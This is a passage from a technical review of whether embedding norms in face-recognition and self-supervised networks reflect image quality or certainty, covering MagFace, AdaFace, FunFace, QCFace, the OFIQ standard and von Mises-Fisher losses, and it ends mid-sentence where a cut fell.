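The flat result for cross-entropy also has a plausible explanation compatible with the IJB-A test. By the end of training, a large network may fit nearly all its training images, so their losses are all close to zero, with little variation for the norm to track. Ranjan and colleagues instead measured recognition errors on people the network was not trained to classify.

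Different measures don't fully explain the conflict, because Kim and colleagues also plotted difficulty. In their AdaFace network, few hard faces had long vectors and few easy faces had short ones. In Meng and colleagues' ArcFace plot, the hardest faces had long vectors.

Meng and colleagues attribute this to the fixed margin, which they think a hard face can satisfy only if its vector is long enough. But ArcFace's margin applies only to the angle, so a longer vector doesn't help satisfy it. A better explanation is that vectors grow as they are updated under cosine losses, and a hard face keeps receiving large updates because it stays at a large angle to its class weight.

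The two experiments probably also differed in which faces were hard. Meng and colleagues altered their training images only by mirroring them, whereas Kim and colleagues also cropped and blurred theirs. Large face collections also contain wrong names, and a sharp photograph under the wrong name is hard for reasons unrelated to its quality. If hard but legible faces tend to get long vectors and illegible ones short vectors, whether norm appears to rise or fall with difficulty would depend on the mix of the two in the training set. Neither group tested this by training the same network with and without the alterations.

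### Image quality and biometric utility

In *FunFace*, Babnik, Boutros and colleagues (2026) compared the embedding norms of an AdaFace network with biometric utility on XQLFW, a face benchmark with large differences in image quality. Biometric utility is how useful an image is for recognising the person. They estimated it with three specialised methods, eDifFIQA, CLIB-FIQA and CR-FIQA. With all three, the norm rose with utility among images with low utility scores, but fell as utility rose among images with high scores.

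A short vector could therefore still help identify the worst photographs in such a system. But among several good photographs of a person, the one with the longest vector may not be the most useful. This is a risk for methods that use the norm as a ready-made quality score, such as the one in *Quality-Aware Prototype Memory for Face Representation Learning* (2023), which divides each norm by the largest in the batch.

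Babnik and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The reversal would fit the same account of vector growth, in which the vectors of very easy faces stop growing early. Because XQLFW contains test images, this explanation would require the vectors of new faces to resemble those of similar training faces. The three utility scores are estimates, and although their agreement makes an error specific to one method unlikely, all three could share a bias.

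The same benchmark also shows a weakness in using BRISQUE as the standard of comparison. When Babnik and colleagues discarded the images with the worst BRISQUE scores, the AdaFace network wrongly rejected a larger share of the remaining same-person pairs. When they discarded by CR-FIQA score instead, the error gradually fell. Meng and colleagues also found that BRISQUE and similar scores were mostly worse than face-specific methods at predicting recognition errors. They suggest this is because such scores don't account for pose, covered faces or the biases of the recognition network. A correlation of 0.52 with BRISQUE is therefore weak evidence for or against the norm following utility. The norm could follow utility by changing with pose and other properties that BRISQUE misses, as it did when Yu and Wei turned the head.

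Babnik and colleagues built the FunFace loss by adding an estimate of utility to AdaFace. This estimate, the certainty ratio, is essentially the cosine between a face and its correct class weight divided by its cosine with the nearest wrong one. A face with cosines of 0.7 and 0.2 has a ratio of 3.5, while one with cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 has a ratio of 1.4. The ratio does not depend on the embedding's norm. FunFace rescales the ratio in the same way as the norm and replaces AdaFace's score q with a weighted average of the two. In the reported results for WebFace4M, a training set of 4.2 million images, the norm has a weight of only 0.1.

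FunFace performs about as well as AdaFace on ordinary benchmarks, but the differences are larger on poor images. With MS1MV2 as the training set, FunFace ranked the right person first for 65.20% of frames in one set of drone videos, compared with 59.00% for AdaFace. However, FunFace was trained with additional image alterations, such as noise and masking, while the AdaFace network was the released version.

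The results on TinyFace, a set of low-resolution faces, allow a fairer comparison. With WebFace4M as the training set, the published AdaFace network ranked the right person first in 72.02% of searches. Retraining it with the additional alterations raised this to 72.99%, and FunFace reached 73.31%. About three quarters of FunFace's improvement over the published network came with the retraining, and the rest with the certainty ratio.

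Accuracy on TinyFace also fell steadily, from 73.31% to 72.32%, as the weight of the norm in FunFace increased from 0.1 to 0.9. Babnik and colleagues conclude that the balance between the two measures matters. But with a weight of 1, FunFace becomes AdaFace, which scored 72.99% when retrained with the same alterations. That rise of 0.67 points is hard to explain if the norm is simply the worse guide, and it is about twice FunFace's advantage over the retrained AdaFace. The density maps are therefore better evidence than the accuracy figures that norm and utility diverge.

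## How can a face network be trained so that the norm means quality?

The MagFace loss that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2021 directly trains the norm to match image quality. ArcFace and AdaFace don't, and in both the norm is only loosely linked to quality. MagFace changes ArcFace in two ways. It makes the margin grow with the norm, so a shorter vector can lower the loss for a hard face. It also adds a penalty that falls as the norm grows, which favors longer vectors for every face. The norm at which these two effects balance depends on how hard the face is to classify.

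### The MagFace loss

For an embedding of norm a, at an angle θ to the class weight of the correct person, the loss is

L = −ln [ e^(s cos(θ + m(a))) / (e^(s cos(θ + m(a))) + B) ] + λ g(a)

Here s is a fixed scale of 64, B is the sum of e^(s cos θ_j) over every other person j in the training set, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a constant margin and no penalty, this is ArcFace. The margin and the penalty are

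m(a) = l_m + (u_m − l_m)(a − l_a) / (u_a − l_a)

g(a) = 1/a + a/u_a²

Meng and colleagues set the lower norm limit l_a to 10 and the upper limit u_a to 110. The margin rises linearly with the norm, from l_m at l_a to u_m at u_a. Of the four margin ranges they tested on a 50-layer network, 0.4 to 0.8 radians worked best, with λ at 35. The penalty g falls from about 0.101 at norm 10 to 0.018 at norm 110, where it levels off.

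With these values, holding the direction fixed and differentiating with respect to the norm gives

dL/da = 0.256 (1 − p) sin(θ + m(a)) − 35 (1/a² − 1/110²)

where p is the softmax probability of the correct person after the margin, and 0.256 is the scale of 64 times the 0.004 radians by which the margin grows per unit of norm. The first term shortens the vector and the second lengthens it. Only the first depends on the face.

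Suppose that an easy face lies 45 degrees from its class weight and a hard one 55 degrees, and that the class weights of 85,000 other people are all at right angles to both. The two faces then compare as follows:

| | Easy face (45°) | Hard face (55°) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct person at norm 30 | 0.9996 | 0.05 |
| Shortening term at norm 30 | 0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Lengthening term at norm 30 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
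| Best norm | about 50 | about 17 |
| Margin at best norm (radians) | 0.56 | 0.43 |

At norm 30, a slightly larger margin barely raises the loss for the easy face, so the penalty outweighs that increase and the vector grows. For the hard face, the margin has already lowered the correct person's probability to 0.05, and the vector shrinks until the margin is small enough.

The best norm falls from about 32 at 50 degrees to 12 at 60 degrees, then flattens and is still about 11.6 at 65 degrees. The norm can therefore separate easy faces from hard ones, but it can hardly distinguish hard faces from unrecognizable ones.

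### What the guarantee covers

Meng and colleagues prove that exactly one norm between l_a and u_a minimises a face's loss (convergence). They also prove that this norm increases when the face lies closer to its own class weight or when the other class weights lie further away (monotonicity).

The proofs make several assumptions. The margin must rise with the norm, either in a straight line or ever more steeply. The penalty must be strictly convex and level off at u_a. It must also be strong enough to outweigh the margin at the lower limit, which requires

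λ ≥ sK / (−g′(l_a))

where K is the steepest slope of the margin. For margins from 0.4 to 0.8, λ has to be at least 25.8, so 35 is enough. Meng and colleagues used the same λ for ranges of 0.35 to 1.0 and 0.25 to 1.6, which would need about 42 and 87. The guarantee doesn't cover those two networks, and a very hard face could have its best norm below 10.

The proofs also require θ + m(a) to be at most 90 degrees. With a margin of 0.4 radians, that limits them to faces within about 67 degrees of their class weight. Meng and colleagues argue that nearly all correctly classified faces meet this condition, but they assume that the angles between a face and the class weights are spread evenly from 0 to 180 degrees. The argument is weak because unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly all close to 90 degrees apart. Breaking the condition does little harm in the example above. A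 face at 90 degrees, perhaps because it is mislabeled, has a best norm of about 12.1, only slightly above the 11.6 of a face at 65 degrees.

A larger gap is that the guarantee covers only training faces. A new person has no class weight, so the loss has no angle θ to act on. The network has to detect from the image alone that a face resembles those that were hard to classify in training, and how well it does this can only be determined by testing.

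### Does the trained norm predict recognition errors?

Meng and colleagues sorted 100,000 images from IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames of about 3,500 people, into eight bands by norm and averaged the images in each band. The average face became more detailed as the norm rose from below 24 to above 36. Some of this detail may reflect more uniform poses rather than sharper photographs, because averaging blurs faces that point in different directions. Individual examples fit both explanations. Images with norms near 15 contained no face or an extremely noisy one, those near 28 were mostly profiles, and those near 35 were clear frontal views.

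About 95% of the images had norms between 24 and 36, although the loss allows norms from 10 to 110.

Error-versus-reject curves, another name for the error-versus-discard curves used in biometrics, give stronger evidence. Meng and colleagues computed them on three standard test sets, with the threshold set to accept one in 1,000 different-person pairs. They compared the MagFace norm with six other scores:

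- BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE, which measure general image quality
- FaceQNet, a network trained on quality labels derived from face comparisons
- SER-FIQ, which runs each image through a network 100 times with random units switched off and measures how much the embedding varies
- DUL, which learns an uncertainty estimate along with the embedding

The MagFace norm gave the lowest error curves throughout, even when a separate ArcFace network did the recognising, so the norm can also predict the errors of a network that didn't produce it. SER-FIQ beat FaceQNet but needs many passes per image, whereas the norm takes almost no extra computation. DUL did well on a test of frontal against profile faces, but on AgeDB-30, which pairs photographs taken decades apart, its errors rose as more images were discarded.

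The comparison leaves out a useful baseline, the norm of an ordinary ArcFace network. Without it, we can't tell from the curves how much of the norm's predictive power came from the new loss.

In Meng and colleagues' plots of training faces, the norm under MagFace rose strongly with the cosine between a face and its class weight, whereas under ArcFace the hardest faces had long vectors. Changing the loss therefore changed what the norm meant. MagFace shows that a network can learn to store quality in the norm, where quality means how easily the network can classify a face. This is not evidence that norms naturally carry this information, just as training a network to output a person's age would not show that embeddings naturally encode age in one particular number.

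### Recognition and the averaging of several photographs

Recognition itself also improved. The table gives the share of same-person pairs accepted on IJB-C by 100-layer networks, at two limits on how many different-person pairs the system may accept:

| Method | One in a million | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 87.96% | 95.56% |
| ArcFace | 85.65% | 95.74% |
| MagFace | 89.26% | 95.81% |
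| MagFace with norm-weighted averaging | 90.24% | 95.97% |

MagFace scores 3.61 percentage points higher than ArcFace at the stricter limit, but only 0.07 higher at the looser one. The stricter figure is also less stable, because IJB-C has about 15 million different-person pairs and the threshold at that limit depends on the 15 or so most similar ones.

MagFace's recognition performance also depends on its margins. With the 50-layer network, ArcFace reached 83.88% at the stricter limit, while MagFace ranged from 81.12% to 85.82% over four margin ranges, two of which did worse than ArcFace. In *QCFace*, Doan-Ngo, Diep and colleagues (2025) retrained both networks with a lower starting learning rate and more image alterations than Meng and colleagues used, and MagFace reached 81.64% and ArcFace 82.85%. The evidence that MagFace improves recognition is therefore weaker than the evidence from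 reject curves that its norm measures quality.

The method in the last row of the table, norm-weighted averaging, uses the norm directly. IJB-C often has several images of a person, and a system usually normalizes their embeddings, adds them and normalizes the sum. Norm-weighted averaging skips the first normalization, so longer vectors count for more. If two photographs have norms of 36 and 24 and their embeddings are 60 degrees apart, the ordinary average lies 30 degrees from each embedding, while the weighted average lies about 23 degrees from the embedding of the better photograph. Most norms fall between 24 and 36, so the weights seldom differ by more than a factor of 1.5.

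Weighting raised the acceptance rate from 89.26% to 90.24% without changing the network. This is fairly direct evidence that the norm holds information about the images that the feature directions don't, though the improvement is about a quarter of the gain from ArcFace to MagFace.

### Adjusting the match score

Cosine similarity ignores the norm even in a MagFace network. Terhörst, Ihlefeld and colleagues (2023), in *QMagFace*, bring it back into the comparison of two single photographs. If s is now the cosine similarity and a₁ and a₂ are the two norms, the adjusted score is

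s + min(0, βs − α) × min(a₁, a₂)

For the 100-layer network, they fitted α at 0.0774 and β at 0.1259 on Adience, a collection of photographs of widely varying quality. The formula leaves scores above about 0.61 unchanged and reduces lower scores by an amount that grows with the smaller of the two images' norms.

Better photographs lose more similarity because two clear photographs that are only moderately similar probably show different people, whereas a poor photograph can lower the similarity of two images of the same person. A pair with a similarity of 0.5 drops to about −0.01 if its smaller norm is 35, but only to 0.21 if its smaller norm is 20. A threshold of 0.1 would reject the first pair and accept the second.

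On tests with single photographs, the adjustment raised the 100-layer network's accuracy from 98.36% to 98.74% when matching frontal to profile faces and from 98.18% to 98.50% when matching faces across large age gaps. Accuracy rose only from 83.90% to 83.95%, or about three of 6,000 pairs, on XQLFW, where the score should help most because each pair combines a good photograph with a much worse one. An 18-layer network's accuracy on XQLFW fell from 69.55% to 68.60%. Terhörst and colleagues attribute losses in the smaller networks to poorer quality estimates.

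They also found that the quality value of a combined video embedding poorly predicted how useful the embedding was, even though the norm worked well for single frames. The quality values of the IJB-A templates may be unreliable for a similar reason, since those templates are also pooled.

### Keeping quality in a separate output

A network can also predict quality with a separate output instead of storing it in the norm. CR-FIQA, one of the methods that supplied the utility scores in the FunFace study, trains such an output to predict how easily the network can classify a face. *ViT-FIQA* (2025), which uses the same training target in a newer type of network, describes the target as the ratio between a face's similarity to the correct class and its similarity to the nearest wrong class, much like the certainty ratio in FunFace. The network learns to predict this ratio from the image because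 the ratio can't be computed for a new person.

The target is close to MagFace's, because the optimal MagFace norm also rises as a face gets closer to its own class weight and farther from the others. The main difference is that the network stores the result in a separate output instead of the norm. This output doesn't constrain the norm or alter the margin, but it needs additional parameters, while a MagFace norm is available from any system that computes the embedding.

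Probabilistic face embeddings (PFE), which Shi and Jain proposed in 2019, represent a face by a Gaussian distribution instead of a point. The mean gives the most likely value of each feature, and the variance gives its uncertainty. When the system compares two faces, it gives less weight to differences in features with a high variance. PFE can therefore describe uncertainty feature by feature, whereas a norm summarises the whole image in one number. For example, if a scarf hides the mouth, the features that depend on the mouth can have high variances while the rest have low ones.

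Terhörst and colleagues object that PFE trains its uncertainty module separately from the recognition network and treats the features as independent. DUL, the method from the reject curves, learns the mean and variance together, which answers the first objection. Meng and colleagues suggest that DUL's weaker result on AgeDB-30 may come from an overly simple Gaussian assumption. One test set is weak evidence for that, and the result could have other causes because they tested their own reimplementation of DUL.

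### What QCFace changes

Doan-Ngo and colleagues accept storing quality in the norm but criticise how MagFace does it. Because the margin depends on the norm, the norm affects how strongly training turns the vector, and the angle affects how strongly training changes the norm. They argue that this coupling can push vectors to misleading lengths. For example, a face vector that starts short but already lies close to its class weight might stay short.

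Their loss, QCFace, separates the two. An ordinary ArcFace loss with a constant margin trains the direction, and an added term trains the norm:

k p (1/a + a/u²) + (1 − p)(1/a + a/l²) − b

Here p is the softmax probability of the correct person, computed without a margin, l is 1 and u is 100. The first bracket is smallest at a norm of 100 and the second at a norm of 1, so p determines where the best norm lies between 1 and 100. Training treats p as a constant, which stops the network from lowering this term by changing the feature's direction. The offset b only shifts the term so that its minimum is zero.

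The constant k makes the best norm rise almost linearly with the probability p. Doan-Ngo and colleagues choose k so that a probability of 0.5 gives a norm of 50.5, halfway between the limits. Their printed formula for k gives a negative number, apparently because of a misprint, but solving for k directly from this condition gives about 3,422. A probability of 0.1 then corresponds to a norm of about 19, and 0.9 to about 87.

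This only works once the probabilities are meaningful. Doan-Ngo and colleagues first trained an 18-layer network with ArcFace alone and reached 99.1% accuracy on LFW, a set of ordinary web photographs. Without this warm-up, accuracy was 81.6% on LFW and 49.9% on AgeDB-30, which is chance level. They report that a larger network and training set can overcome the problem.

On IJB-C, the 100-layer QCFace network trained by Doan-Ngo and colleagues accepted 88.85% of same-person pairs when false matches were limited to one in a million, six percentage points more than their ArcFace network. The added loss term never directly changes a vector's direction, so the improvement must be indirect. A likely cause is that gradients under a cosine loss are inversely proportional to the norm. Giving easy faces norms near 100 therefore reduces their influence on training and increases the relative influence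 of hard faces. It also increases the influence of mislabeled faces, which get short vectors too, a limitation that Doan-Ngo and colleagues acknowledge.

The improvement may also be partly due to weak baselines. The 88.85% figure is slightly below the 89.26% that Meng and colleagues reported for MagFace, although the two are hard to compare because the training differed.

It is still unclear whether QCFace's norm is a better quality score, because Doan-Ngo and colleagues evaluated it with histograms and example faces rather than reject curves. They note that MagFace norms form two separate peaks on a test set of frontal and profile faces, and call this overfitting to pose. Meng and colleagues found the same two peaks and took them as a sign that the norm works. The two interpretations fit different meanings of quality, since a sharp profile image has high fidelity but often low biometric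 utility.

### MagFace in an international standard

In April 2025, ISO/IEC published standard 29794-5 on measuring the quality of face images (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its reference software is Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), described in *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* by BSI, Germany's federal agency for information security. OFIQ checks individual properties, such as whether the eyes are open, and gives each image an overall score from 0 to 100.

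That overall score comes from a 50-layer MagFace network, according to *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)* (Busch, 2024) and slides from July 2026 (Busch, 2026). Busch, who worked on the project, lists enrolment in the European Union's border Entry-Exit System at German airports among OFIQ's first uses. Even with the norm converted to a fixed scale, the right threshold for acceptable quality depends on the system and its use, according to the *OFIQ FAQ* from eu-LISA, the EU agency that maintains OFIQ.

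The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently compares algorithms that score face image quality. The main test in its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* compares webcam photographs from border arrivals with visa-style portraits. NIST uses 15 accurate recognition algorithms and sets the threshold so that they wrongly reject 1% of same-person pairs. It then discards the 1% or 5% of webcam photographs with the lowest quality scores and measures the false rejection rate again. Perfect quality scores would bring that rate to zero after discarding 1%, but in practice the quality algorithms give good scores to some of the photographs that fail to match.

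*NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) used this kind of test to compare three algorithms submitted by the German company secunet, and the one that OFIQ uses gave the lowest errors. Busch had called OFIQ the best performer in NIST's evaluation in 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*, others held leading positions by September 2025, with Fraunhofer IGD first when NIST discards 1% of the images. These rankings can't isolate the effect of the MagFace loss because they compare complete programs, which also differ in how they find and align faces.

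A score can also predict errors better than other scores and still not be worth using. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value extremely limited for its biometrics use cases* reports on research for the US Department of Homeland Security, which has to spend time and resources on another photograph when it acts on a low score. The researchers thought OFIQ was more promising for choosing the best of several existing images.

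## Does the norm carry certainty when the loss compares only directions?

MagFace and QCFace train the norm to match image quality. But self-supervised networks such as SimCLR and SimSiam, and many metric-learning networks, compare embeddings only by cosine similarity, so their loss doesn't depend on the norm. Several groups have still found that the embedding norms in such networks vary with how familiar or clear an image is, and with whether the network classifies it correctly.

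### Familiar and unfamiliar photographs

*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, which linked norm with frequency in simulations, also reports norms on real photographs. SimCLR and SimSiam networks were trained for 512 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images, and every norm was divided by the training-set average. CIFAR-10 test images, which are new photographs of the same ten classes, had only slightly shorter vectors than the training images, while CIFAR-100 images had much shorter ones. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the short vectors. This rules out the possibility that one collection's images give short vectors in any network. Both collections use photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so resolution can't explain the difference either.

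Three further tests compared images within a dataset. Draganov and colleagues divided each norm by the largest in the dataset, sorted the images into 20 bins of equal width, and kept only bins with more than 50 images. They then compared the bins on three measures:

| Measure | Result in bins with longer vectors | Meaning of "confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier | Higher | Correctness |
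| Accuracy of the consensus of several human labellers (CIFAR-N) | Higher | Legibility and unambiguity |
| Entropy of about 50 human labels per image (CIFAR-10H) | Lower | Unambiguity |

The entropy in the last row is 0 when all labellers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two classes. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 measures familiarity, the remaining meaning.

Rarity, difficulty and disagreement among labellers often occur together in ordinary photographs, so these tests can't establish which of them the norm follows. A car half hidden behind a tree, for example, is rarer than a fully visible one, harder to classify, and more likely to be labelled differently by different people. SimCLR and SimSiam are trained without labels, so disagreement among people can be related to the norm only through something in the images themselves. If the norm depended only on how often training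 updates an embedding, common kinds of images would have long vectors even when people disagreed about their labels. The CIFAR-10H images with disputed labels had shorter vectors on average, so that explanation holds only if most of them were also unusual.

### From bins to single images

Accuracy can rise steadily across bins of feature norm even when the norm only weakly predicts whether a single image is classified correctly. Suppose that five equally large bins, ordered from shortest to longest vectors, have accuracies of 80%, 84%, 88%, 92% and 96%. Most images are classified correctly even in the lowest bin. If the norm gives no further information within a bin, a randomly chosen correct image has a longer vector than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 65% of the time (an AUROC of 0.65). Small bins also give noisy averages. With 51 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error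 is about 6 percentage points.

Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, measured the relation image by image. They trained classifiers with different losses and computed how well the embedding norm separated correct from wrong predictions on test images. The table shows the AUROC on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and the two CIFAR sets:

| Dataset | Ordinary cross-entropy | Cosine loss | ArcFace | Loss that uses the norm as certainty |
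|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The norm predicted correctness at least as well under the cosine loss, which doesn't depend on it, as under ordinary cross-entropy, where it directly affects the softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, it did much better under the cosine loss. This is the strongest evidence for reading an untrained norm as confidence, because it concerns single images and real errors. But the table compares norms only with other norms, so it doesn't show whether the norm adds information beyond the same classifier's softmax confidence.

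The ArcFace result also differs from what Meng and colleagues saw in face recognition, where the hardest training faces had long vectors. Scott and colleagues used test images, which the network was not trained on. Repeated large updates during training may lengthen the vectors of hard training images but not those of hard test images.

Scott and colleagues suggest that training pulls the embedding of an ambiguous image towards several classes, and that these pulls cancel and leave it near the origin. This can't be the whole explanation, because an update under a cosine loss never shortens the embedding it acts on. Opposite pulls lengthen it slightly if they come in successive steps, and leave its length unchanged if they cancel within one step. Any shortening would have to come from elsewhere, such as weight decay or updates for other images, which change the same weights.

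Another explanation is the network's structure. *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (Kirchhof, Roth and colleagues, 2022) describes the embedding as a sum of vectors for the parts of an image that help to identify its class. If a photograph shows a car's grille, lights and badge, their vectors point in similar directions and add up to a long one. A crop that removes two of these parts shortens the sum. The norm would then be a rough count of recognisable evidence, which would explain why both unfamiliar objects and badly cropped familiar ones have short vectors.

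### The norm as a concentration

Cosine similarity treats embeddings as points on a sphere. To express uncertainty about where an image belongs, a network can replace its point with a distribution over the sphere. The usual choice is the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, a bell-shaped distribution around a central direction. At an angle θ from the centre, its density is

C(k) × e^(k cos θ)

Here k is the concentration, and C(k) makes the total probability equal to 1. When k is 0, all directions are equally likely. When k is 2, the density at the centre is about 55 times the density on the opposite side. In three dimensions, the average cosine between a random draw and the centre is

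coth(k) − 1/k

which is about 0.54 for a k of 2 and 0.95 for a k of 20. These are the cosines of 57 and 18 degrees.

The exponent, k cos θ, links the distribution to the norm. If μ is the unit vector pointing to the centre and x is any other unit vector, k cos θ equals the dot product of kμ and x. The single vector kμ can therefore describe the whole distribution, with its direction giving the centre and its length giving the concentration. Scott and colleagues, and Kirchhof and colleagues, propose reading an embedding this way, so that a longer vector means a narrower distribution.

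Treating an embedding's length as the concentration k of a von Mises-Fisher distribution is a choice of notation, and it doesn't show that the lengths a network produces match its real uncertainty. Multiplying every embedding by 5 leaves a cosine loss unchanged, but it turns a k of 2 into a k of 10, which in three dimensions raises the average cosine with the mean direction from 0.54 to 0.90. The same k also implies less concentration in higher dimensions. In 512 dimensions, a k of 20 gives an average cosine of only about 0.04, and reaching 0.95 takes a k of about 5,000.

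k has a definite meaning only if the loss uses it. The loss in the last column of Scott and colleagues' table does this by drawing random directions from each embedding's vMF distribution and averaging over the draws. In high dimensions, training failed with standard starting weights because the average cosine barely changes with length when vectors are short, leaving almost no gradient. They therefore chose starting lengths that gave an average cosine of 0.4, which requires a k of about 1.3 in three dimensions and 244 in 512.

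Among test photographs of cars, this loss gave the shortest vectors to those showing cars far from the camera or at awkward angles, and the longest to those showing nearby cars in plain poses. But using the norm in the loss did not reliably make the norm a better predictor of errors. The AUROC rose from 0.93 with the plain cosine loss to 0.97 with this one on MNIST, and fell from 0.90 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10.

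### What happens when training uses the norm

Kirchhof and colleagues' 2022 metric-learning method represents both images and classes as distributions. It draws about five directions from each image's von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution and calculates how well they fit each class. When an image's embedding has a small norm, the draws are more scattered, so all classes receive similar scores and the probabilities are flatter. The norm therefore acts as an inverse temperature for each image, as it does in an ordinary classifier.

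They tested retrieval on classes absent from training, measuring the share of images whose nearest neighbour shows the same class. This share rose from 63.2% to 64.8% on birds and from 78.8% to 82.1% on cars. Most of the gain probably came from letting a class vary more in some directions than in others, rather than from using the image norm. In a comparison of the components, the first added 2.1 points on birds and 1.7 on cars, and the norm added only another 0.6 and 0.3.

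The norm helped during training, but comparing finished embeddings by Euclidean distance, which depends on the norm, instead of cosine similarity lowered retrieval scores by up to 5.34 points. This makes sense if the norm reflects the photograph more than the object in it. The embeddings of a clear and a badly cropped photograph of the same car can have similar directions but different norms, which increases the Euclidean distance between them.

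Kirchhof and colleagues looked at example images to check whether these norms reflected ambiguity. Many of the car images with the smallest norms were missing characteristic parts or contained several distracting objects. The difference also appeared among images of the same car model, so differences in how distinctive the designs are don't fully explain it. However, the examples were hand-picked from the extremes, so they provide little evidence about images with intermediate norms.

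Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, measured this across whole datasets. Their loss, MCInfoNCE, is a version of InfoNCE that draws directions from each image's vMF distribution and averages over the draws. Suppose an ambiguous image is paired with a cat in one training step and a dog in the next. A narrow distribution around "cat" fits the dog very badly, which the loss penalises heavily. A wide distribution places some draws near each, so the network gets a lower loss with a low concentration.

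Under ideal conditions, a model that reaches the lowest loss provably assigns every image its correct concentration. The proof assumes that the true uncertainty follows a vMF distribution, that the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, and that the typical spread between positive pairs is known. In practice, this spread is a setting the researcher has to tune.

On artificial data with known concentrations between 16 and 32, the rank correlation between true and estimated values was 0.82. For clearer inputs, with true values between 64 and 128, the correlation was 0.64 and the typical error was about 125. The estimates were too confident, mainly because averaging a limited number of draws biases the loss. In these experiments a separate output produced the concentration, so the results support the loss but not the use of the norm.

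For photographs, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh used the norm itself. They trained a network on CIFAR-10H, with classes drawn from the human labels, and compared norms with two indicators of ambiguity on held-out images. Norm-based uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the amount removed by random cropping, but only 0.29 with the entropy of human labels. Labellers agree almost completely on most CIFAR-10 images, so there is little disagreement for the norm to reflect. Still, the second result qualifies the smooth CIFAR-10H trend that Draganov and colleagues found across bins, because the relation was weak for single images even in a network trained to express ambiguity through its norm.

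Success on the artificial data also did not predict success on photographs. ELK, a loss related to the 2022 method, recovered the artificial concentrations best, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but its correlation with human disagreement on the photographs was only 0.14. HIB, an older loss, had a correlation of −0.02 on the artificial data and 0.28 on the photographs.

### New datasets

All of these tests of ambiguity and correctness used images similar to the training data. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), in *URL*, asked whether uncertainty estimates still work on new datasets. They trained networks on ImageNet with eleven methods and tested them on images of birds, cars and online products. An embedding counted as correct if its nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. They calculated how often a wrong embedding had higher uncertainty than a correct one, which is again an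 AUROC with 0.5 as chance.

Only one method used the raw norm, a network trained with plain InfoNCE, and Kirchhof and colleagues class it among the baselines that failed this test. The best methods were MCInfoNCE, at 0.569, and a network that predicts its own loss, at 0.568. Both used a separate output for uncertainty rather than the norm. A classifier trained on the new classes reached 0.68, so even the best methods were less than halfway from chance to that score.

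The ranking changed when Kirchhof and colleagues tested how well the methods distinguished the new datasets from ImageNet. The raw norm was among the best, with an AUROC of 0.73, while the methods that directly predicted a loss or variance did worse. The InfoNCE norm measured familiarity much better than correctness. It could often show that a bird photograph was unlike ImageNet, but it was a poor guide to which bird photographs the network would confuse.

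To save computation, Kirchhof and colleagues started all networks from versions already trained on ImageNet, so some of the difference in norm may come from that earlier training rather than from InfoNCE.

The failure on new datasets is consistent with the high AUROC values that Scott and colleagues found. Their test images belonged to the training classes, where an unusual image is also more likely to be misclassified, so familiarity alone can predict many errors. When all images are unfamiliar, differences in familiarity may not help much in identifying which ones are ambiguous or easy to confuse.

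### CLIP norms and image quality

CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, places matching images and texts in similar directions and also ignores length. CLIP-IQA rates a photograph by comparing its CLIP embedding with those of the texts "a good photo" and "a bad photo". In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that the norm of the image embedding rises with human quality scores, even among images with nearly the same CLIP-IQA score. On smartphone photographs, the norm separated poor images better, while the text comparison was more reliable among good ones.

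The norm also varied with content, and images of similar quality but different subjects had clearly different norm distributions. A short CLIP vector could therefore mean either a poor photograph or a subject that tends to produce short vectors. This is more of a problem when comparing unrelated photographs than when comparing versions of the same one.

To correct for content, Liao and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry in the embedding, divide by the standard deviation of those values, compress the large values, and average the result. Adding this score to the text comparison raised the average rank correlation with human ratings over six datasets from about 0.64 to 0.69, without training on ratings.

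As the formula is written, however, this score depends on how evenly the magnitudes are spread over the vector's entries, not on the vector's length. For example, the entries 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it gives 6 and 8. Doubling the vector also doubles the standard deviation, so division gives 6 and 8 again. The improvement is therefore evidence that CLIP embeddings contain information about quality beyond the text comparison, but not that the norm supplies it. The evidence for the norm itself is the direct comparison with human scores.

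### Can such a norm be calibrated?

Since such a norm has no absolute scale, a user has to convert it into a probability with labelled images that were not used for training. The simplest way is to sort these images by norm, divide them into bins, and measure the accuracy in each. The confidence for a new image is then the accuracy of its bin. With the five bins from the earlier example, it would be 80% for an image in the bin with the smallest norms and 96% for one in the bin with the largest. The labelled set has to be fairly large, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 images has a standard error of 4 points.

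This procedure can make the average confidence correct without making the norm more informative. In the example, the expected calibration error would be close to zero on similar images, while the AUROC would stay at about 0.65. Giving every image a confidence of 88%, the overall accuracy, would also be well calibrated but would not distinguish between images. For this reason, the URL benchmark tests the order of uncertainty scores rather than their values. Kirchhof and colleagues add that no one can calibrate such scores without knowing the task, because the chance of an error depends on the number of classes and on what counts as an error.

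The alternative is to let the norm affect the probabilities during training. On CIFAR-100, Scott and colleagues compared the calibration error of the softmax confidence before and after fitting a single temperature on held-out images:

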